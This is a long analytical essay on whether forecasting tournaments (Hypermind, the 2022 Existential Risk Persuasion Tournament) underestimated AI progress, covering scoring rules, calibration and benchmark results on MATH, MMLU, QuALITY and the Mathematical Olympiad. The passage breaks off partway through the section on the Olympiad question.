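# Have forecasters systematically underestimated AI progress? Evidence from tournaments on language models and biology

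## What does it mean to underestimate AI progress?

AI forecasting is the practice of stating what AI systems will be able to do, and by when, in a form that later events can check. Since 2021 several research groups have put questions of this kind to panels of skilled forecasters and of specialists in AI or biology, and a common reading of the results is that the panels expected too little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, puts the claim in its strong form: AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". One result makes this easy to believe. In 2022 a panel of practised forecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's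 *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

A forecast like that can look foolish in hindsight even if it was reasonable when the panel made it. To judge whether it was reasonable, we need to know how such panels work and how many other forecasts they made.

### How a forecasting tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. The Olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants and 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams, argued, revised their forecasts and explained their reasoning, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations.

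FRI recruited superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that, for the XPT, this meant a record in the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on crowd forecasting. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the criteria vary between studies, and recent work often applies the word to the pooled judgement of a group. Domain experts are recruited for their knowledge of a subject, such as AI or virology, whether or not they have ever made a scored forecast.

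The reason to ask generalists about AI is that they may forecast as well as experts do. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said the Good Judgment work showed ordinary people matching experts, and perhaps beating them, in some domains. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, says the wider literature shows that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly in their own field. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, and Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI. A question about machine mathematics three years ahead is more technical and longer-range than most of the questions they earned that reputation on.

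The form of a forecast depends on the question. If the answer is yes or no, each participant gives one probability. If the answer is a number or a date, each gives a distribution, usually as a few percentiles. The XPT asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human;
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
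- solve programming problems of job-interview standard;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

The superforecasters' 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles were 2035, 2060 and 2120, meaning they saw a 5% chance that such a system would exist by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060, and a 95% chance by 2120. The tails of the distribution are the dates before 2035 and after 2120.

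A question resolves when someone determines the answer using rules the organisers set beforehand. Clear rules can make a question easy to check but much narrower than what people want to know. For example, the XPT asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable human work, by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it exists by 2030. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a standing trade-off between questions that matter most for policy, which may take decades to resolve, and questions that resolve soon but are of debatable relevance. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved.

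Scoring has to give forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her real probability. A standard example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

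Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, she scores 0.81 when it happens and 0.01 when it does not, so her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she rounds down to 0% to look decisive, she expects 0.10. If she says 30% to look open-minded, she expects 0.13. In general, with true belief q and stated probability p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q.

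*Foresight Arena* (2026) cites average Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill. A single miss can score far worse than these averages. If an event happens after someone gave it a 2.3% chance, that forecast scores 0.955. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored 0.998, only slightly worse. The Brier score therefore barely shows whether a panel called an event unlikely or all but impossible, and readers who want to know that have to look at the probabilities themselves.

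Organisers usually reduce a panel's answers to the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 60%, the median is 3% but the mean is 15.2%, because the one very high answer raises the mean without changing the median. FRI found that taking the median in the XPT improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters, but doing so also hides disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, cites a 2025 expert survey on whether AI will, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%, so any single number would misrepresent a large part of the panel.

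### When is a forecast too low?

People say that forecasters "underestimated" AI progress in at least three situations, and these call for different amounts of evidence.

In the mildest sense, a forecaster underestimates progress when the outcome exceeds her median, the value she thought reality equally likely to exceed or fall short of. This should happen to a good forecaster half the time. In mid-2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, forecast the best AI scores a year later on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and at the 66th for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. His median was therefore a little high on MATH and a little low on MMLU, and neither result is a reason to think less of his forecasting.

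An outcome far in the tail of a forecast is more serious. According to the same blog, superforecasters in a 2021 contest expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. Their distribution may have been at fault as much for being too narrow as for being centred too low. A forecaster who also guessed 13% but gave 50% a fair chance would still have been wrong, but not astonished. Overconfidence of this kind produces surprises in both directions. Forecasters can correct it by widening their distributions rather than shifting them all upwards, which would correct a consistent tendency to guess too low.

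Small probabilities may also be unreliable as measurements. Speaking about forecasts of human extinction, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Extinction is much harder to put a number on than a medal in mathematics, but some of the difficulty remains at 2%, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure.

Forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress if, across many questions, their forecasts are too low more often, or by a wider margin, than a calibrated forecaster's would be. A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match frequencies, so events she puts at 10% happen about one time in ten. The median or tail of a forecast on a single question can't show systematic underestimation.

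Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens. If she is well calibrated, this was a one-in-ten occurrence. If events of this kind really have a 50% chance, the outcome was five times as likely. A reader who initially gave this second hypothesis a 10% probability should now give it about 36%. That is a substantial change, but the forecaster is still more likely than not to be well calibrated.

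The table shows how often at least a given number of ten independent events would happen if a calibrated forecaster gave each a 10% chance.

| Events that happen, out of ten given 10% each | Chance if the forecaster is calibrated |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7% |
| At least 4 | 1.3% |
| At least 5 | 0.16% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion |

One hit out of ten is to be expected. Three should raise some doubt about the forecaster's probabilities, and five would make them very hard to defend. Ten would multiply the odds in favor of the rival hypothesis by almost ten million, enough to overturn any sensible prior opinion. But this calculation assumes that the questions are independent. A single advance in AI can settle several at once, so ten surprises may amount to only two or three independent ones.

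The same table shows why a collection of striking misses is weaker evidence than it seems. If a perfectly calibrated panel had given a 2.3% chance to one outcome on each of 38 questions, at least one of those outcomes would still happen 59% of the time, and anyone looking for a miss afterwards would find it. The Olympiad forecast is stronger evidence if it belongs to a set that was chosen in advance and includes the accurate forecasts.

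Forecasts can also be biased without missing badly on any question. If outcomes land above the median forecast on seven questions out of ten, that is weak evidence of bias, since at least seven would land above it by chance 17% of the time. Ten out of ten would happen by chance only once in 1,024 trials, so it would be strong evidence even if every outcome fell comfortably inside the forecasters' ranges.

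A forecast below the outcome can still overestimate progress, for example when it predicts a cost. XPT superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but FRI gives the actual cost as $7.50, so they were too optimistic about the technology.

### Scores, effects and dates

Forecasts of AI progress are also about different things. Some are about a benchmark score, others about a real-world effect, such as how much faster people work with an AI system, and others about the date of a broad milestone such as AGI. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it starts to measurably change the economy or security. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

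Benchmark scores are the easiest of these to check forecasts against, because the test already exists and the question resolves within a year or two. Most of the evidence about forecasters' accuracy on AI therefore comes from them. But developers aim at well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so a forecaster who underestimated a score may not have underestimated the ability behind it.

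An AI system's effects in the world depend on much more than its ability. People have to learn to use it, organisations have to rearrange work around it, and some tasks suit it badly. The RAND report cites a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced software developers using the AI coding tools of early 2025 took 19% longer than they did without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the figure should not be applied to current ones. The trial still shows that developers overestimated AI's effect on their work at a time when benchmark scores were climbing quickly. Effects can also lag far behind adoption. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, although software spreads faster than wiring.

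Forecast dates for broad milestones are the hardest to judge, partly because they depend so much on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound similar. Forecasts in the XPT were similarly sensitive. Its superforecasters put the four-condition system at 2060, yet in a follow-up survey they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform society as deeply. Some answers in that survey were also inconsistent with each other. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance to "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. They gave only a 3%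 chance to growth of that size by 2100, even though that allows 30 more years for it to happen.

No one can yet score these forecasts against actual outcomes. For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict other forecasters' answers and earn more for closer predictions. This gives participants a reason to think hard about distant questions, but it measures how well they know other forecasters' opinions. Hadshar says in a companion post on the tournament's AI risk forecasts that it is unknown whether people who do well at this also make more accurate long-range forecasts.

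A forecaster's error about one of these therefore doesn't show whether she was wrong about the others. She can forecast far too low a score on a mathematics benchmark and still overestimate how much the same system helps a working programmer. Her date for AGI may depend on a view about robotics or regulation that neither result tests. Low benchmark forecasts do bear on her AGI date if she chose a late date because she expected slow progress on benchmarks, but readers need to see her reasoning as well as her number to know that.

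## How far off were the first benchmark forecasts, from 2021 to 2023?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilistic forecasts. The group chose four benchmarks and asked entrants to forecast the best score any AI system would have reached on each by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Entrants gave a probability distribution for each date. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, split across the four dates with more for the later ones.

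Steinhardt called Hypermind's users professional forecasters, and Planned Obsolescence called them superforecasters. But anyone could sign up and enter, so their skill probably varied more than "superforecasters" suggests.

### The four benchmarks

The forecasters were most wrong about the MATH benchmark. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. In one of the easier problems, the solver must work out how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7. An AI system has to produce the final answer itself rather than pick from a list of options, and a program checks it against the correct one.

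To see how hard the problems were for people, the researchers gave several university students 20 problems each, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. The best AI system, a version of GPT-2 with extra mathematical training, solved 6.9% of the test set. GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but lacked the extra training, solved 5.2%.

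*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a knowledge test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many of the questions came from practice papers for real exams. Each has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts, each answering in their own field, would get about 90%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%.

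The other two benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether an image classifier still gives the right label after someone has altered the picture to fool it. Steinhardt regarded Adversarial CIFAR-10 as a measure of robustness, which matters for safety, and the other three benchmarks as measures of capability.

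### The outcomes in June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score on 30 June 2022 | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Towards the upper tail, but plausible |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Towards the lower tail, but plausible |

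Two of the four outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the outcome. If the forecasters had been calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. The two misses were not fully independent, since both came from progress in language models, so they are somewhat weaker evidence against the forecasters than the 5% figure implies. The MATH miss is still hard to excuse because it was so large.

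A useful measure of such errors is the share of the change that forecasters foresaw, meaning the predicted change divided by the actual change. On MATH, they predicted a rise of 5.8 points and the score rose by 43.4, so they foresaw 13% of the change. On MMLU, they foresaw 44% of the change if the starting value is UnifiedQA's 48.9%, but only 24% if it is 53.9%, the score listed for a fine-tuned GPT-3 on a leaderboard that Steinhardt consulted a year later.

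The contest's forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10. Steinhardt found this "somewhat worrying" because capabilities had improved faster than forecast while robustness had improved more slowly. One question is weak evidence for that contrast, but it does show that the forecasters did not underestimate progress on every question.

### Minerva and the date of the MATH record

The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

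The best score before Minerva was about 7%. If Google had published Minerva a day later, on 1 July, the question would have resolved at about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high.

Minerva's score was difficult to foresee partly because several improvements arrived together. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), he lists the main ones:

- Google started from PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The 540-billion version of Minerva scored 7 points higher than the 62-billion version.
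- The researchers trained it further on scientific papers and web pages, and kept the formulas that earlier collections of web text had often stripped out.
- They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before giving an answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.
- They had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. This added almost 17 points, because wrong attempts tend to disagree with each other while right ones agree.

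Research in 2021 gave reason to doubt that the third of these would help. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that their models became less accurate when asked to write out steps before answering. They had also estimated that, if the existing trend held, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on MATH. Minerva passed 40% about fifteen months later with about 5 × 10^11. However, their estimate covered only making models bigger, and they had said that large gains would need new methods. Minerva used new methods, so its result was consistent with what they had said. Almost nobody expected those methods to come so soon.

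### The later dates of the 2021 forecasts

If the 2022 miss had been an accident of timing, the forecasts for later years should have been more accurate. The table gives the median forecasts for MATH made in 2021.

| Date | Median forecast made in 2021 | Best score by that date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 69.6%, and almost certainly above 85% |

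Because a record score can't fall, the 69.6% reached by June 2023 is a minimum for both later dates. It exceeds the forecast for 2025 by almost 18 points, two years early. For June 2023, the forecasters foresaw 22% of the actual increase, up from 13% previously, but their error grew from 38 to 49 percentage points.

Later scores widened the gap. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, although readers commenting on Steinhardt's second review disputed whether a score with such tools should count. By April 2025 even small models did as well without code. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that three models with only 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of the GPT-2 model that scored 6.9% in 2021, scored 85% to 87% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The best large models would have done at least as well.

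So releasing Minerva a day later would have prevented a miss on only the first of the four forecasts. In 2021 the crowd expected models to take about four years to reach a score on MATH that they reached within one.

### Were the forecasters careless?

The Hypermind entrants may not have tried very hard, because the prizes were small. Steinhardt estimated them at about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 for each date. The platform also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which could have made their intervals too narrow. And people who mostly forecast geopolitics may not have known enough about AI.

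He had three other pieces of evidence to set against this.

Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, entered the contest and published his predictions. He thought MATH looked "extremely challenging" and expected slower progress on it than the crowd did, so his forecast was even further from the actual score. He also forecast a lower score than the crowd on MMLU. He later said that he would have given higher scores more weight if the platform had let him, but that the actual MATH score of 50.3% would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland came 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round despite missing badly on two questions. He still finished in the upper half because the crowd had also missed badly.

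Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its track record and interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group could enter any distribution, so neither low pay nor a restrictive interface can explain its forecast. Minerva's score of 50.3% in June 2022 fell at about the 75th percentile, which means Samotsvety saw only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher. That score would have been unremarkable in 2026, but because it came four years early, it must have been much further into the tail of whatever the group would have forecast for 2022.

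The evidence about machine-learning researchers is weaker, because none of them had registered forecasts in advance. Steinhardt argued that they would have done worse than Hypermind, citing himself as the first example. He had helped create the MATH benchmark and expected it to stay difficult. When the contest's first forecasts came in, he wrote that the prediction of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 was a "big update" for him. Even 80% by 2028, which he got by extending the crowd's trend, seemed "wild" to him. He and his students believed that he expected faster progress than most researchers did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

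His own view is well documented because he published it before the results. His claim about other researchers is based on impressions and one remark. This evidence is enough to conclude that some well-informed people expected even less progress than the crowd did, but not that the typical researcher did.

Given these checks, carelessness is a poor explanation for the MATH miss. It is harder to rule out for MMLU, where the miss was smaller. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have put the MMLU outcome inside his 90% interval.

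### The forecasts for June 2023

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt challenged researchers to put their own forecasts on record, and did so himself on 17 July 2022. He and his students spent an hour making the forecasts, and *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains their reasoning.

For MATH, they estimated the future score in several ways. The score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a sudden jump, and assuming 60% of the earlier rate gave 71%. Adding up possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its answers, also gave about 71%. They put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, based on how often new language models appeared. Steinhardt settled on a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% after seeing that the crowd on Metaculus,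 another public forecasting platform, was at 74%.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model held the record on MMLU. Minerva was much better on the scientific and technical subjects, which make up a third of the test. Steinhardt calculated that a model with the strengths of both would already score 74.2%, and chose a median forecast of 82%.

The Hypermind crowd, now forecasting again with the 2022 results in front of it, was lower on both.

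| Forecast in July 2022 for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the time | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | About the same as Steinhardt's |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt had obtained by combining two existing models. He pointed this out publicly in July, and Hypermind kept its question open until mid-August, but the outcome, set by OpenAI's GPT-4, was still far outside the final Hypermind distribution. The change implied by the July median was 26% of the actual change.

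On MATH, though, Hypermind did well. Its July median captured 72% of the change, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt judged its final forecast better than his own because it was narrower and still contained the outcome. Steinhardt and Metaculus had both guessed slightly too high, and continuing the trend from 2021 would have overshot by more than 15 points. Informed forecasters could therefore overestimate progress on MATH a year after the contest's largest miss, which was on the same benchmark.

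Steinhardt had forecast well, with the outcomes at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, and he also checked whether his reasoning had been right. The new MATH record came from researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on worked solutions. He had predicted most of the sources of improvement, including a better-trained base model and better chain-of-thought methods. But he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, and that a new system might be worse than Minerva in some respects. The GPT-4 system, for instance, had far less specialised mathematical training. A better way of choosing among the model's answers would have added about 10 points, bringing the score near 80%, but that result broke the contest's rules on training data. His forecast had also allowed for a score that high.

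He judged that Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Its distributions were very similar to his but leaned a little towards faster progress, which helped more on MMLU than it hurt on MATH.

### Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasters

On the basis of these results Steinhardt ranked five sources of forecasts, from best to worst:

1. Metaculus and Steinhardt himself, roughly equal
2. The AI experts in the XPT
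3. The superforecasters in the XPT
4. Hypermind

Hypermind came last because it was badly calibrated: outcomes fell far outside its stated range on half the questions, as had also happened the year before. One participant suggested in a comment that some of the entries behind the 2023 forecasts might not have been updated, which would partly explain the crowd's error.

The rankings of the two XPT groups were provisional. The tournament had asked about the best scores in 2024 and 2030, so in August 2023 there was no outcome to compare with the forecasts. Steinhardt used the current Metaculus forecast for 2024 as a stand-in because it drew on another year of information. He then checked the probability it gave to the score exceeding each group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated forecast, that probability should be near 5%.

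| Source of the 2022 forecast for 2024 | Chance of exceeding its 95th percentile on MATH, according to Metaculus | Same for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 7% | Not given |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

By this test, both XPT groups' forecasts looked too low, and the superforecasters' were lower than the experts'. But the test is only sound if Metaculus was right about 2024. If its forecasters had become too optimistic after GPT-4, the XPT forecasts would look less accurate than they were. Steinhardt had some reason to trust Metaculus because it had done well in 2023, but that record consisted of two questions, and his own high ranking depended on the same two. He acknowledged that the sample was small.

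The ranking was also the opposite of what he had believed a year earlier, that AI researchers expected even less progress than generalist forecasters. He suggested that researchers who volunteer for a tournament may be better forecasters than most, and that effort also matters. In 2022 he was thinking of opinions from hallway conversations, whereas the XPT's experts had written down numbers, with small prizes for accuracy.

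## What did the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament get wrong about AI?

When Steinhardt ranked the XPT's forecasters in 2023, none of the tournament's benchmark questions had resolved. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a study of the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology.

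### Who took part and what they did

FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. It took participants through four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts to weigh the dangers of faster science, they began by forecasting alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later FRI merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. The groups debated 59 questions, some with several dates attached, which probably explains FRI's total of 172. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31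 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

FRI's 2025 accounts of the tournament list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants, while Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The discrepancy hardly matters for the results below, because FRI reports each group separately.

Who the experts were matters more. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. But the experts had volunteered, so they were not a representative sample of their fields, and they may have been unusual. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about advanced AI is common in that movement. Readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped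 out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Only five to nine AI experts answered each of the tournament's long-range questions about AI, compared with roughly 30 superforecasters, according to Hadshar's tables. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the experts' median a lot.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, *The Extinction Tournament*, discusses a worry about the incentives, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. Most of the money therefore rewarded other things, including persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of intermediate steps. That worry doesn't apply to a benchmark question about 2024, which FRI could score within a few years.

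The debates seem to have been less lively than FRI had hoped. In the comments under FRI's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. That participant had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another wished throughout that the teams could have talked on calls instead of exchanging written comments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views on the long-run threats.

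### The four AI outcomes

The AI results in FRI's study cover three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, had also been in the Hypermind contest. The third, QuALITY, tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
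|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%.

It is unclear how bad these forecasts were, because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary calls the numbers probabilities of "the achieved outcomes" without defining the phrase. For a benchmark, it could mean a score at least as high as the actual one, or a score close to it. A forecaster whose median was exactly right would give the first a 50% chance, but might give only 10% to a narrow band around the actual score. If the numbers measure the second, a low probability could come from an excellent forecast.

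The first reading is much more likely. FRI presents the figures as evidence that scores were higher than expected, which only makes sense if each figure is the chance of that score or higher. The experts' MATH forecast also fits this reading. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt gives their median for 2024 as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%. On a smooth distribution through those two points, a 21.4% chance of "this score or higher" corresponds to a score in the high 80s, which is plausible for 2024.

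*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) gives a different figure for 2024. It asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result by 1 January 2025, and it resolved at 94.8%. If FRI had used that score, the experts' probability should have been only a little above 5%. The dates may explain the difference. OpenAI's o1 model, which scored about 95%, appeared only in September 2024, so a question that closed earlier in the year would have resolved lower. FRI may also have averaged the experts' individual probabilities, in which case a few optimists would have raised the figure. Either way, the best score on MATH in 2024 was well above the experts' median.

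If the probabilities do mean "this score or higher", the XPT forecasters did not miss as badly as the Hypermind crowd had in 2022. Two of Hypermind's four outcomes fell outside its 90% intervals. In the table, the XPT experts' intervals contained all four outcomes, and the superforecasters' intervals contained all but the Olympiad result. Steinhardt's provisional test, based on how likely each outcome was to exceed a group's 95th percentile, therefore made both groups look somewhat worse than the actual results did.

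The forecasters' errors all went in the same direction, which counts against them. If a forecaster is calibrated, outcomes land in each tenth of her distribution one time in ten. The probability she gave to a score at least as high as the actual one is therefore as likely to be 85% as 15%, and it averages 50% over many questions. For the Olympiad, the equivalent is the probability she gave to gold by the year it happened. The superforecasters' probabilities averaged 9.7%, and the experts' averaged 24.6%.

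If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25. But the questions were not independent, since better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks. If a single cause settled all four questions, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The real chances are somewhere in between, which is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress and weaker evidence that the experts did.

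The four outcomes together also support the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the questions were independent. If they were, the experts' joint probability for the outcomes would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. The ratio would be closer to the two to four seen on individual questions if a single cause determined all four outcomes.

FRI's averages cover only these four outcomes and leave out the other indicators of AI progress among the tournament's 38 resolved questions.

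### MATH before and after Minerva

The superforecasters' final forecast for MATH was much higher than their first. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Google had published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, and the typical first-stage forecast was made in July. The superforecasters either had not heard about Minerva or allowed for a gain of less than five points. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%.

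Steinhardt blames the low forecast on the forecasters' failure to predict Minerva. He allows that some of them may have run out of time, but still considers the failure a sign of poor intuitions about the subject. The AI experts did not make the same mistake in the first stage, but they may have seen the Minerva result rather than predicted it, since it came out shortly before forecasts were due and people who work in AI were more likely to have seen it.

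By October the superforecasters had raised their forecast a great deal, but Steinhardt's comparisons imply that their median was still below 80%. Their 95th percentile was below the experts' figure of 95%, and their distribution was wider than the experts', with more than 15 points between the median and the 95th percentile.

Some participants warned during the tournament that they might underestimate AI progress. One cited Steinhardt's review of the earlier contest's 2021 forecasts and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" In the arguments about AGI that Hadshar collected, one team wrote that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", and another observed that progress in specific areas of AI was often ahead of expert predictions.

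Other arguments lowered the AGI forecasts. Several teams reported the view that existing methods would reach their limits and that AGI would need a new breakthrough. One pointed out that the field was about 75 years old and had a long history of failed optimistic predictions. These are reasonable grounds for caution about AGI, but much weaker grounds for caution about a mathematics benchmark two years ahead, where one new model had just raised the record by more than 40 points.

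The superforecasters knew about the earlier underestimate, and many adjusted for it, but they still gave the MATH outcome only a 9.3% probability. Their revision was in the right direction but too small, much like the Hypermind crowd's revision on MMLU that same summer.

It is hard to know what caused the revision. Minerva's result was widely known by October, but by then FRI had also put the superforecasters in teams with experts, who could have told them about it or argued for higher numbers. Neither side persuaded the other about existential risk, which suggests that the published score did more than the debate to change the forecasts, since a test score is easier to accept from an opponent than an argument about the end of the century.

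Part of the progress on MMLU that forecasters were trying to predict had already happened in private. A participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, wrote that they had withdrawn from the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. OpenAI announced that result, 86.4%, in March 2023. The other forecasters were estimating future progress from a public record of 67.5%, which was already well below the real frontier.

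### The Olympiad question

Both groups gave their lowest probabilities to the Olympiad gold medal. FRI asked for the year in which an AI system would win one, so the 2.3% and 8.6% are the probabilities they gave to a win by 2025.

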